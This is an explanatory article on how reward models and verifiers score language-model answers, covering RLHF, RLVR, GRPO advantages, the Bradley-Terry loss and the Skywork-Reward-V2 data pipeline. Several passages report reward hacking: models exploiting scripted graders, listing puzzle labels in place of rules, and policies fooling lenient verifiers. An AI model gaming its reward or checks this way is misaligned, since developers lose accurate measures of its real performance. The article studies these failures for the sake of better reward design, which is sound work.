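# Reward models for language-model tasks that have no checkable answer

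## How rewards are used to train language models

In language-model training, a reward is a number that represents how good an answer is. Late in training, the model writes answers, and developers score them and adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A program can calculate the score for a sum or a piece of code, but not for an essay, a piece of advice or a research report. For those, developers usually use a reward model, a second model that has learned to score the first model's answers.

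Before any training with rewards, a model goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has picked up a great deal of information, but it continues text when a user would want an answer. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), an open textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

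Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own answers and these are scored. It therefore requires only a way to recognise a good answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires someone who can write one. Reinforcement learning also steers the model away from its own bad answers, which supervised fine-tuning cannot do directly.

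OpenAI's InstructGPT made this order standard in 2022. According to the *RLHF Book*, it used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Later recipes have added stages and sometimes changed their order, but the parts are much the same.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy generates several answers to each prompt in a batch. The answers differ because tokens are selected partly at random. A scorer gives each finished answer a number, and the training program then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of higher-scoring answers more probable and those of lower-scoring answers less probable. The next step uses the updated policy.

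Training a language model with rewards can require millions of scored answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek on its reasoning model of that name, describes training steps of 32 questions with 16 answers each. An experimental version, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 such steps, or more than five million scored answers. People cannot score answers at that rate, so the scoring has to be automated.

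Developers rarely want the highest possible score at any price. The usual objective has two terms:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer written by the policy π, r(x, y) is the answer's score, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The first term rewards high scores, while the second penalizes the policy for drifting away from π_ref, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

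KL divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. It can be estimated by sampling many answers from the policy, dividing the probability the policy gave each answer by the probability the reference model gives it, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models are identical. If the policy gives a short answer a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.7. If the reference model instead gives it 0.001, the ratio is 200 and its logarithm is about 5.3. The penalty is therefore largest for answers that the reference model would almost never have produced.

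The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy for quality. If training optimizes an imperfect score too strongly, the policy drifts toward text that no one wanted. The *RLHF Book* gives examples such as repeated passages, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

The size of the penalty is a matter of judgement. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 for R1 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it eventually moves. Many later reasoning projects dropped the penalty altogether. According to the *RLHF Book*, they could let the policy explore because their training runs had grown longer and their rewards had become harder to exploit. Practice still varies. Of two papers from May 2026, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample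 Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes the penalty in its formula and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits it. Both use a program to check answers, but the original reason for the penalty still applies when the score is a learned estimate.

### From scores to updates: GRPO

A score means little on its own. A 7 is good news on a prompt where the policy usually gets 4, and bad news where it usually gets 9. What the update needs is the advantage, meaning how far an answer beats the policy's usual level on that prompt. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), estimates the usual level with an extra neural network, often about as large as the policy, which takes up memory and is hard to train well. DeepSeek found a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath* (2024): sample a group of answers to the same prompt and let the group's average serve as the usual level. This is GRPO, group relative policy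 optimization. The formula is

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four answers to one prompt that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Each token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so training makes the first and last answers more probable and the middle two less. Other groups behave differently:

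| Scores of four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 7.1, 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 | 7.05 | 0.05 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

A lone success gets a bigger push than a common one. A group in which all the answers score alike teaches nothing, and for that reason many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. (In practice the program adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, to avoid dividing by zero.)

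The bottom row matters most for tasks without a checkable answer. A reward model that scores two answers 7.1 and two answers 7.0 produces the same update as a program that marks two answers right and two wrong. If the 0.1 difference is noise, the policy is trained on it as strongly as on a real difference in quality. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant described in the *RLHF Book*, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in that row would shrink to 0.05 and −0.05. This change was meant to remove a bias towards questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, but it also means that a rare success on a hard problem changes the policy less.

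GRPO also keeps PPO's safeguard against a single batch moving the policy very far. Once updates have raised the probability of a token in a good answer by some margin, often 20 percent, above its value at sampling, that token stops contributing. A token in a bad answer stops contributing once its probability has fallen by that margin.

Training on rewards can reinforce only answers that the policy writes. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, which used a small model by today's standards, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems on which the most common of several answers was right, but not the share on which at least one answer was right. The training had apparently made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. That may not hold for the much longer training runs that came later, but it explains why developers care so much about the model they start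 from.

### Where the score comes from

Nothing in the procedure so far depends on who or what does the scoring. Two sources of reward dominate.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the reward model then scores the answers that the language model writes during training. The method requires paid raters, but it can be used for almost any task where people can have an opinion about the answers. The *RLHF Book* gives the example of a prompt that asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. Scoring a reply means judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no definitive correct answer to compare it with.

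The comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback do not always come from humans. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them. This is far cheaper than paying raters, but Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that it also introduces the comparing model's biases into the reward, such as a preference for its own style of answer.

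Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, here a program that decides whether an answer is correct. If a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the policy can reason in any way, and the program extracts the final number and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs the policy's solution against a set of tests. RLVR needs no raters during training, but each prompt needs a known answer or a checking function, which only some kinds of task can provide.

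A checkable task can have many right answers, as when many different programs pass the same tests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the paper that gave RLVR its name, used 29,946 prompts, exactly half of which included constraints on form, such as a requirement to write exactly three paragraphs. A few lines of code can count the paragraphs, but this verifier doesn't measure whether they are worth reading.

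The two methods are mathematically similar. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Pan and colleagues conclude that the wider family of methods also differs mainly in what the reward means, and much less in how the algorithm uses it. A developer who wants to train a model on essays can therefore use the same algorithms that work for mathematics, but still needs a way to score the essays.

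### The rise of verifiable rewards

Researchers had trained language models on the correctness of their answers since at least 2022, mostly in small experiments or in ways that weakened the model's other abilities. In November 2024, Tülu 3 made such training one stage of a general recipe. The team first fine-tuned on example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally ran RLVR using PPO. The gains from this last stage were modest. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3 to 87.6 percent, and the average over all tests from 64.7 to 65.1.

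Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's. The verifier alone worked better, and the extra score seemed mainly to add noise. But they ran that test on school mathematics, where the verifier already captures nearly everything that matters, so the result provides little evidence about essays.

OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, had shown that reinforcement learning on a larger scale could improve reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish its recipe. DeepSeek published much of its own in January 2025. To make R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning to a base model without fine-tuning it first, and gave equal weight to rewards for a correct final answer and for the required layout. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

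DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy learns to raise its score without giving better answers. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process. This judgment applied to the reward models DeepSeek had at the time, and it was very influential because many later reasoning models followed R1's approach.

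Correctness rewards also left R1-Zero with weaknesses. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and added learned reward models in the final stage, for general prompts only. It used these preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) interprets this order as a safeguard, since the preference-based rewards became usable only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

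The final stage was short, but it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6, and on the similar ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. Most mathematics and code scores changed only slightly. Part of the gain in helpfulness may be a better fit to the tests' style of judging. Both tests use a language model to pick the better answer, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the comparisons for training its reward model.

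DeepSeek concludes in its report that dependable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks remains an open challenge. For R1, it made do with human-annotated examples and a few hundred steps of training. Kyars (2026) writes in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to an online textbook, that the more verifiable a task is, the more a model can improve at it, and calls writing "extremely unverifiable".

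People often ask language models for writing, advice and research, and they can often tell a good answer from a poor one. Training a model on these tasks requires a score, even when no program can check the answer. The score must rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, do so millions of times at an acceptable cost, and stay accurate while the model learns to raise it.

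## Deciding whether a task can be checked

The first step in designing a reward is to work out how much of the task a program can check. Tasks fall into three broad kinds:

| Kind of task | Examples | Difficulty for a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Solving a Sudoku; sorting a list of numbers | A short program can recognise any right answer |
| Hard to verify | Deriving a formula in physics; diagnosing an illness from case notes | A right answer exists, but it can take many forms, or only an expert would recognise it |
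| Non-verifiable | Writing a short story; advising someone on a change of career | Competent people disagree about which answer is best |

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) distinguishes verifiable tasks from hard-to-verify ones by whether simple rules can grade an answer or the grader has to reason about it.

A program can check some verifiable tasks without having a right answer in advance. *RLVE* (2025), which describes a collection of automatically generated training problems, checks a Sudoku by testing the filled grid against the puzzle's constraints. But a program can grade a competition mathematics problem only if someone has supplied the answer. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates these two cases. The difference affects how much work it takes to add training problems, since a program can generate Sudokus endlessly, but every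 mathematics problem needs a supplied answer.

Some tasks look subjective only because the prompt leaves out information. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where more test results can settle the answer. But which of two stories is better depends on the reader, so no further information would settle it.

Many requests mix all three kinds, so it is usually more useful to classify the parts of a task than the whole. For example, someone might ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. A program can compare the dose in the answer with a published maximum. Whether the advice fits this person's medical history has a right answer, but it takes a clinician to recognise it. Whether the tone is reassuring or dismissive is a matter of judgement.

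### Verifier's law

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, collects examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Some tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Checking can also take longer than producing the answer, as when someone fact-checks an essay or spends years testing a diet that took one sentence to propose.

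In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much checking helps, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. One model solved each problem and another, without seeing the right answer, accepted or rejected the solution. They defined the gain from checking as the share of accepted solutions that were right minus the share of all solutions that were right. If a model solves 60 percent of problems and 80 percent of the accepted solutions are right, the gain is 20 points. Gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks. They were small on every task when a model checked its own work, perhaps because recent reasoning models already check themselves while answering.

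Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in this sense to the extent that it has five properties:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
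- the verdict closely tracks real quality;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and not only pass or fail them.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade had the first four properties, and that models have solved most of them. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular, so there are few unverifiable tasks to compare them with. Majumdar compared the best scores on different kinds of benchmark. Mathematics scores that had levelled off were close to the maximum, while scores on most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below it. That fits the law, although the way a writing test is marked may also limit its top scores.

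The word "proportional" is only a loose description, since verifiability has no unit and nobody has measured the relationship. Progress on loosely defined tasks has also been fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models succeeded on 76 percent of the company's staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. A Claude model judged what counted as success, which weakens the evidence, and code is easier to check than most open-ended work.

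A check that is easy to run also doesn't help if the policy never passes it, because the policy can't learn from a group of answers that all score zero. The blog post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a task in which models had to reproduce an experiment. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when the work was scored as pass or fail, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for verifiable rewards, mainly because the attempts were too poor for any check to tell them apart.

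### Making more of a task checkable

Developers can often make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a set of tests, or by changing what the model has to produce. Each method loses part of the original task.

**Checking the end state.** An agent is a model that acts through software tools. If a customer asks one to move a flight, a program can compare the airline's database afterwards with the state it should be in, whatever steps the agent took. This check ignores what the agent told the customer and the agent's reasons for acting. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested a checker that looked only at whether a decision was right. When it had to choose between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the decision, it did no better than chance, choosing wrongly 50.4 percent of the time.

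End-state checks are also hard to write well. *Veritas* (2026) studied checks that language models write for agent tasks. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench, these checks erred mostly by rejecting correct work, while the benchmark's official checks more often accepted wrong work. Agents can exploit checks that accept wrong work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test in which 13 leading models exploited scripted graders at rates from 0 to 22.3 percent.

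**Checking form with code.** Checks on length, headings or forbidden words, like the paragraph counts in Tülu 3, are easy to write but reveal little about quality. The risk grows when the checked property is meant to stand in for another that the code doesn't test. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which a model had to find the rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were right. Models trained on such rewards often listed the labels instead of giving a rule, and one did so on up to 74 percent of the hard puzzles.

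**Turning a question into a choice.** A multiple-choice answer is easy to check against a key, but the model can work backward from the options. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering. OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 62.9 percent, and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 69.3 to 55.6 percent. Some of the drop is due to the loss of lucky guesses.

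The effect on training was larger. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote problems on the same subjects in different formats and trained a small model on each format. Multiple-choice problems raised the model's average test score from 13.3 to 25.2, while problems that required a full mathematical expression raised it to 31.8. The model trained on multiple choice did worse even on multiple-choice tests, scoring 29.3 against 43.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

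**Writing a proof in Lean.** Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. This check removes nearly all doubt about whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to translate the problem into Lean. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean cannot check whether the translation expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that no one could prove. A valid Lean proof may also be hard for a person to follow, so this check is a poor fit when the user wants an explanation.

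### When a correct answer fails the check

A rule-based verifier for mathematics usually extracts the final answer, tidies its notation and compares it with the reference answer. Each step relies on someone having anticipated the answer's format. Aggarwal and colleagues found a checker that treated −4in and −4ni as different, partly because the two answers used different typesetting commands for i. A checker may also treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different.

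A checker can also fail in simpler ways. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checker set-ups. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 percent, and adding a full stop at the end was sometimes enough to get an answer rejected. One checker also allowed a relative error of 0.01 percent, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. Real models do not produce these rewrites at the same rates, so the figures are better evidence that the checkers are fragile than of how many correct answers they would reject in a training run.

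*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on models' answers to mathematics problems. When the verifiers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99 percent of the time. But they recognised only 86 percent of right answers on average, and fewer than 60 percent on general science questions. They also missed more right answers when the models were stronger. In GRPO, a wrongly rejected answer scores below the successes in its group, so training makes the model less likely to give that right answer.

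A model-based verifier can avoid many of these errors. It is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. It does not have to solve the problem, and it can recognise matches that no written rule covers.

Aggarwal and colleagues measured the difference this makes in training. They trained the same small model on two sets of problems, using a rule-based checker called math-verify, a small verifier model or the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the model's average score across their tests was 13.3. Afterwards it was:

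| Verifier used in training | Problems with mostly numerical answers | Problems with complex mathematical answers |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (small model) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large model) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier mattered little when most answers were numbers, but a lot when they were matrices, equations or sets. Another language model graded some of the tests, which might have favoured the model-based verifiers. But the gap was just as clear on the 2024 AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, with scores of 5.5 percent using math-verify and 22.7 percent using GPT-OSS-120B.

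Not every model is a good enough verifier. The small verifier had agreed with human annotators on 83 percent of a set of disputed answers, yet the policy trained with it on complex answers ended up worse than before training. Model-based verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers, whereas rules tend to reject correct ones. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, while a rule-based checker accepted none. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples of o3 accepting a set of solutions that was only partly correct, and some verifiers accept an empty answer.

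Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Rules checked each answer first, and a model then checked only the answers the rules had rejected. This raised the trained policy's average score from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7 percent. The combined method recovers correct answers that the rules miss, but a policy that learns to fool the model can still get wrong answers accepted.

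Neither method helps if the reference answer is wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes tasks that no agent seemed able to solve. A leading cause was that the reference solution and the verifier used the same derivation and shared a mistake, so every correct answer failed. The developers now trust such a result only after independently checking the expected answer by substituting it into the original problem.

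### A procedure for a new task

1. List what a good answer needs. Mark the items on which competent people would agree whether an answer meets them.
2. For each marked item, look for a check that needs no answer key, such as a set of constraints, a test of the code or the final state of a database. Write down what the check ignores.
3. If an item needs a reference answer, obtain one and confirm it by a different route. Use rules alone if right answers come in only a few forms. Otherwise use rules first, and a strong model-based verifier for the answers they reject.
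4. Mark a hundred or more of the policy's own answers by hand and compare the verdicts. Count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately, and try some empty and irrelevant answers too. Repeat this during training, because the policy's answers will change.
5. See how often the policy passes. If it never does, start with easier problems or give credit for smaller requirements.
6. Use a reward model, or a rubric of weighted criteria, for the items that are left. In the ibuprofen example these include the tone, which training would otherwise ignore.

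## Training a reward model on human comparisons

A rule for the tone of an answer about ibuprofen is hard to write, but most people who see two versions can say which they would rather receive. A scalar reward model, which outputs a single number with no written reasoning, learns from these choices.

Much of the standard procedure comes from two OpenAI studies. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT. The models in both studies are long out of date, but developers still use the same loss function.

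### Collecting the comparisons

The prompts should resemble the ones the policy will receive, so Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from requests that customers had sent to earlier versions of the model. The answers should come mostly from the model about to be trained, because the reward model will have to rank that model's answers.

Raters then pick the better answer. They don't have to agree on a scale, where one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. In the summarisation study, raters first read each summary without the original post and wrote down how they understood it, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then read the post, chose a summary and marked how confident they were. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

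For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. But the pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them all into one dataset. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

A language model can also compare answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did for R1. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes an early method that used both kinds of judge, in which people chose the more helpful answer and a language model chose the less harmful one.

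### Replacing the output layer

At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Its last layer converts that list into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course based on the *RLHF Book*, shows that this change takes only a few lines of code. The model reads the prompt and the answer, and the new layer calculates the score at the final token.

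The new layer starts with random weights, while the rest of the network starts with the weights from its earlier training. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network and generates no text, so scoring millions of answers is practical. The reward model can also be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to train policies of up to 175 billion, both to save computing power and because training larger reward models could be unstable.

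### The Bradley-Terry loss

Raters supply choices, but the model outputs scores, so training needs a formula that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength p, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A neural network can output negative numbers too, so developers let the score r be the logarithm of the strength, which means p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

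P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

Training looks for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the rejected one, this means maximising σ(r_w − r_l) across the dataset. Taking the logarithm turns a product over many pairs into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise:

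loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the reward model scores a reassuring answer about ibuprofen at 1.2 and a dismissive one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the reassuring answer is σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the rater prefers it, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater prefers the dismissive answer, the predicted probability of that choice is σ(−0.8) = 0.31, and the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17.

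The label also affects the size of the correction, which is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected. That probability is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The unexpected label therefore produces a correction more than twice as large as the expected one, whether the model was wrong or the rater made a mistake.

If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the more reassuring of two answers, the average loss is lowest when that answer scores 0.85 higher than the other, because σ(0.85) ≈ 0.70. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer, which can differ from how much better it is. A spelling mistake that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a medical error that most people miss.

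Some developers have also used the strength of each preference. According to Lambert, Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that the reward model had to leave a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was strong. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it was helping less and less.

### Scores have no fixed level

Adding the same constant c to both scores leaves the loss unchanged:

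(r_w + c) − (r_l + c) = r_w − r_l

If the two ibuprofen answers scored 6.2 and 5.4 instead of 1.2 and 0.4, the probability would still be 0.69 and the loss 0.37. Each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. One network computes all the scores, which probably keeps these constants from varying too much, but the loss doesn't make a 3 on one prompt equivalent to a 3 on another.

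After training, both OpenAI teams shifted their reward model's scores by a constant so that human-written answers averaged zero. The shift is the same for every prompt, so any score differences between prompts remain.

No score means "correct", because the loss requires only that the preferred answer score higher than the other, and both may be wrong. An outcome reward model avoids this by training on single answers labeled right or wrong, and it outputs the probability that an answer is right. Lambert warns against confusing the two types. A Bradley-Terry model still learns only to rank answers, even when each training pair contains a right answer and a wrong one.

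This causes trouble when a training run also includes checks that give 0 or 1. Mediocre advice with a score of 5.4 would seem to beat a correct proof with a score of 1. GRPO fixes this by subtracting the average score for each prompt, which cancels the constant, but it does not correct the relative size of two rewards for the same answer. If the reward model scores an answer that fails a 1-point check 3 points above an answer that passes, the failing answer still gets the higher total reward.

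### Using the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Human comparisons leave the scores uncertain by an additive constant, but adding the same constant to all n scores doesn't change which is highest. Each delivered answer takes as much compute as generating n ordinary answers, plus the compute for scoring them.

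Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the answers that the reward model scores highest, a method known as rejection sampling. Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt and describes two ways to choose among them. Keeping the best answer to each prompt requires comparing scores only within a prompt. Keeping the highest-scoring answers across the whole dataset can fill the training set with answers to easy prompts, and with a Bradley-Terry model it may also favour prompts whose scores happen to be high.

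The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser with 1.3 billion parameters this way, and raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43 percent. Stronger optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries at first but eventually made them worse.

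### How often raters agree

Pairs of raters in the summarisation study chose the same summary 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. For InstructGPT, agreement was 72.6 percent among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group. *HREF* (2024), a later benchmark for following instructions, reports average agreement of 67.0 percent among raters who had passed a screening test, ranging from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 kinds of task.

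Reward models predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater does. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4 percent of the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6 percent of the choices of other raters. Stiennon and colleagues also measured agreement on pairs in which the same model had written both summaries:

| Model that wrote both summaries | Rater and rater | Reward model and rater |
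|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% |

Agreement was lowest after reinforcement learning, probably because the summaries had become more alike. The 60.4 percent figure has a standard error of almost 6 points, but the reward model's figure fell too. This is a problem because training relies on the reward model to rank several answers from the same improving policy.

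How much better a reward model could do depends on why raters disagree. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each rater misses it equally often, independently of the others. An agreement rate of 72.6 percent then means each rater finds the better answer about 84 percent of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A perfect reward model would match a rater's choice about 84 percent of the time. If raters instead all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, no model could do better than 72.6 percent, and InstructGPT's reward model had almost reached that limit.

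At least some of the disagreement about summaries came from raters' mistakes. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, which would not happen if choices on the disputed pairs were random. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95 percent of the time, although people can also talk each other into agreeing.

Random labeling errors shrink the gaps between scores but, given enough data, tend to leave the order intact. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs, and found that leaving out low-confidence labels or less reliable raters did not improve the reward model. Errors that raters share, such as favoring confident-sounding answers, are more serious because the reward model learns them more thoroughly with more data.

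Some disagreement comes from people's preferences themselves, not from error. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course lists ways these preferences violate the assumptions behind a single score. Preferences change over time, depend on how the question is framed and combine several qualities. They can also be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three choices.

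### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version of the procedure at a far larger scale. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and used the 26 million that passed its checks to train eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. It put nearly all its effort into the labels and trained the models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

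The team checked the data in two stages. In the first, language models wrote a guideline for each pair, describing what a good answer to that prompt needs. Human raters used the guideline to decide which answer was better. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but the final decision was theirs. The team then trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong and searched the collection for similar pairs. Language models labelled those pairs, given related human decisions as examples. The team repeated this eight times.

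The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. One of its filters kept a pair only if the original label matched the prediction of a reward model trained solely on human-verified pairs, and matched the judgment of either a second reward model or a group of language models. In a sample, people agreed with 86 percent of the labels this stage kept and 92 percent of those it reversed.

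Fewer than 20 raters worked on the project over about nine months, at a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week and a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That comes to roughly 100,000 human decisions, well under 1 percent of the final dataset. Liu and colleagues tested how much the working conditions of these raters mattered, using the average score on a set of reward-model benchmarks:

| Labels added to the starting data | Average score |
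|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| Raters saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Raters also saw the guideline and other notes on the pair | 72.1 |
| Raters also followed the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

The three groups of raters labeled different pairs, which could explain differences of up to 0.6 points. That may account for all of the first gain, but the last gain is much too large. In a related test, filtering with language models alone added only 0.1 points.

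Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, whereas about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding by Stiennon and colleagues that removing doubtful labels did not help. The likely explanation is that they had trained and supervised all their own raters for a single task, while the public datasets followed many different standards and contained mostly machine-written text, so errors in the public datasets were less likely to cancel out.

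The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the earlier 70-billion-parameter model averaged 73.8. It also matched human choices on 81.2 percent of a private test set, while GPT-4o matched them on 74.3 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the agreement rates from InstructGPT, because the Skywork raters skipped pairs with no clear winner.

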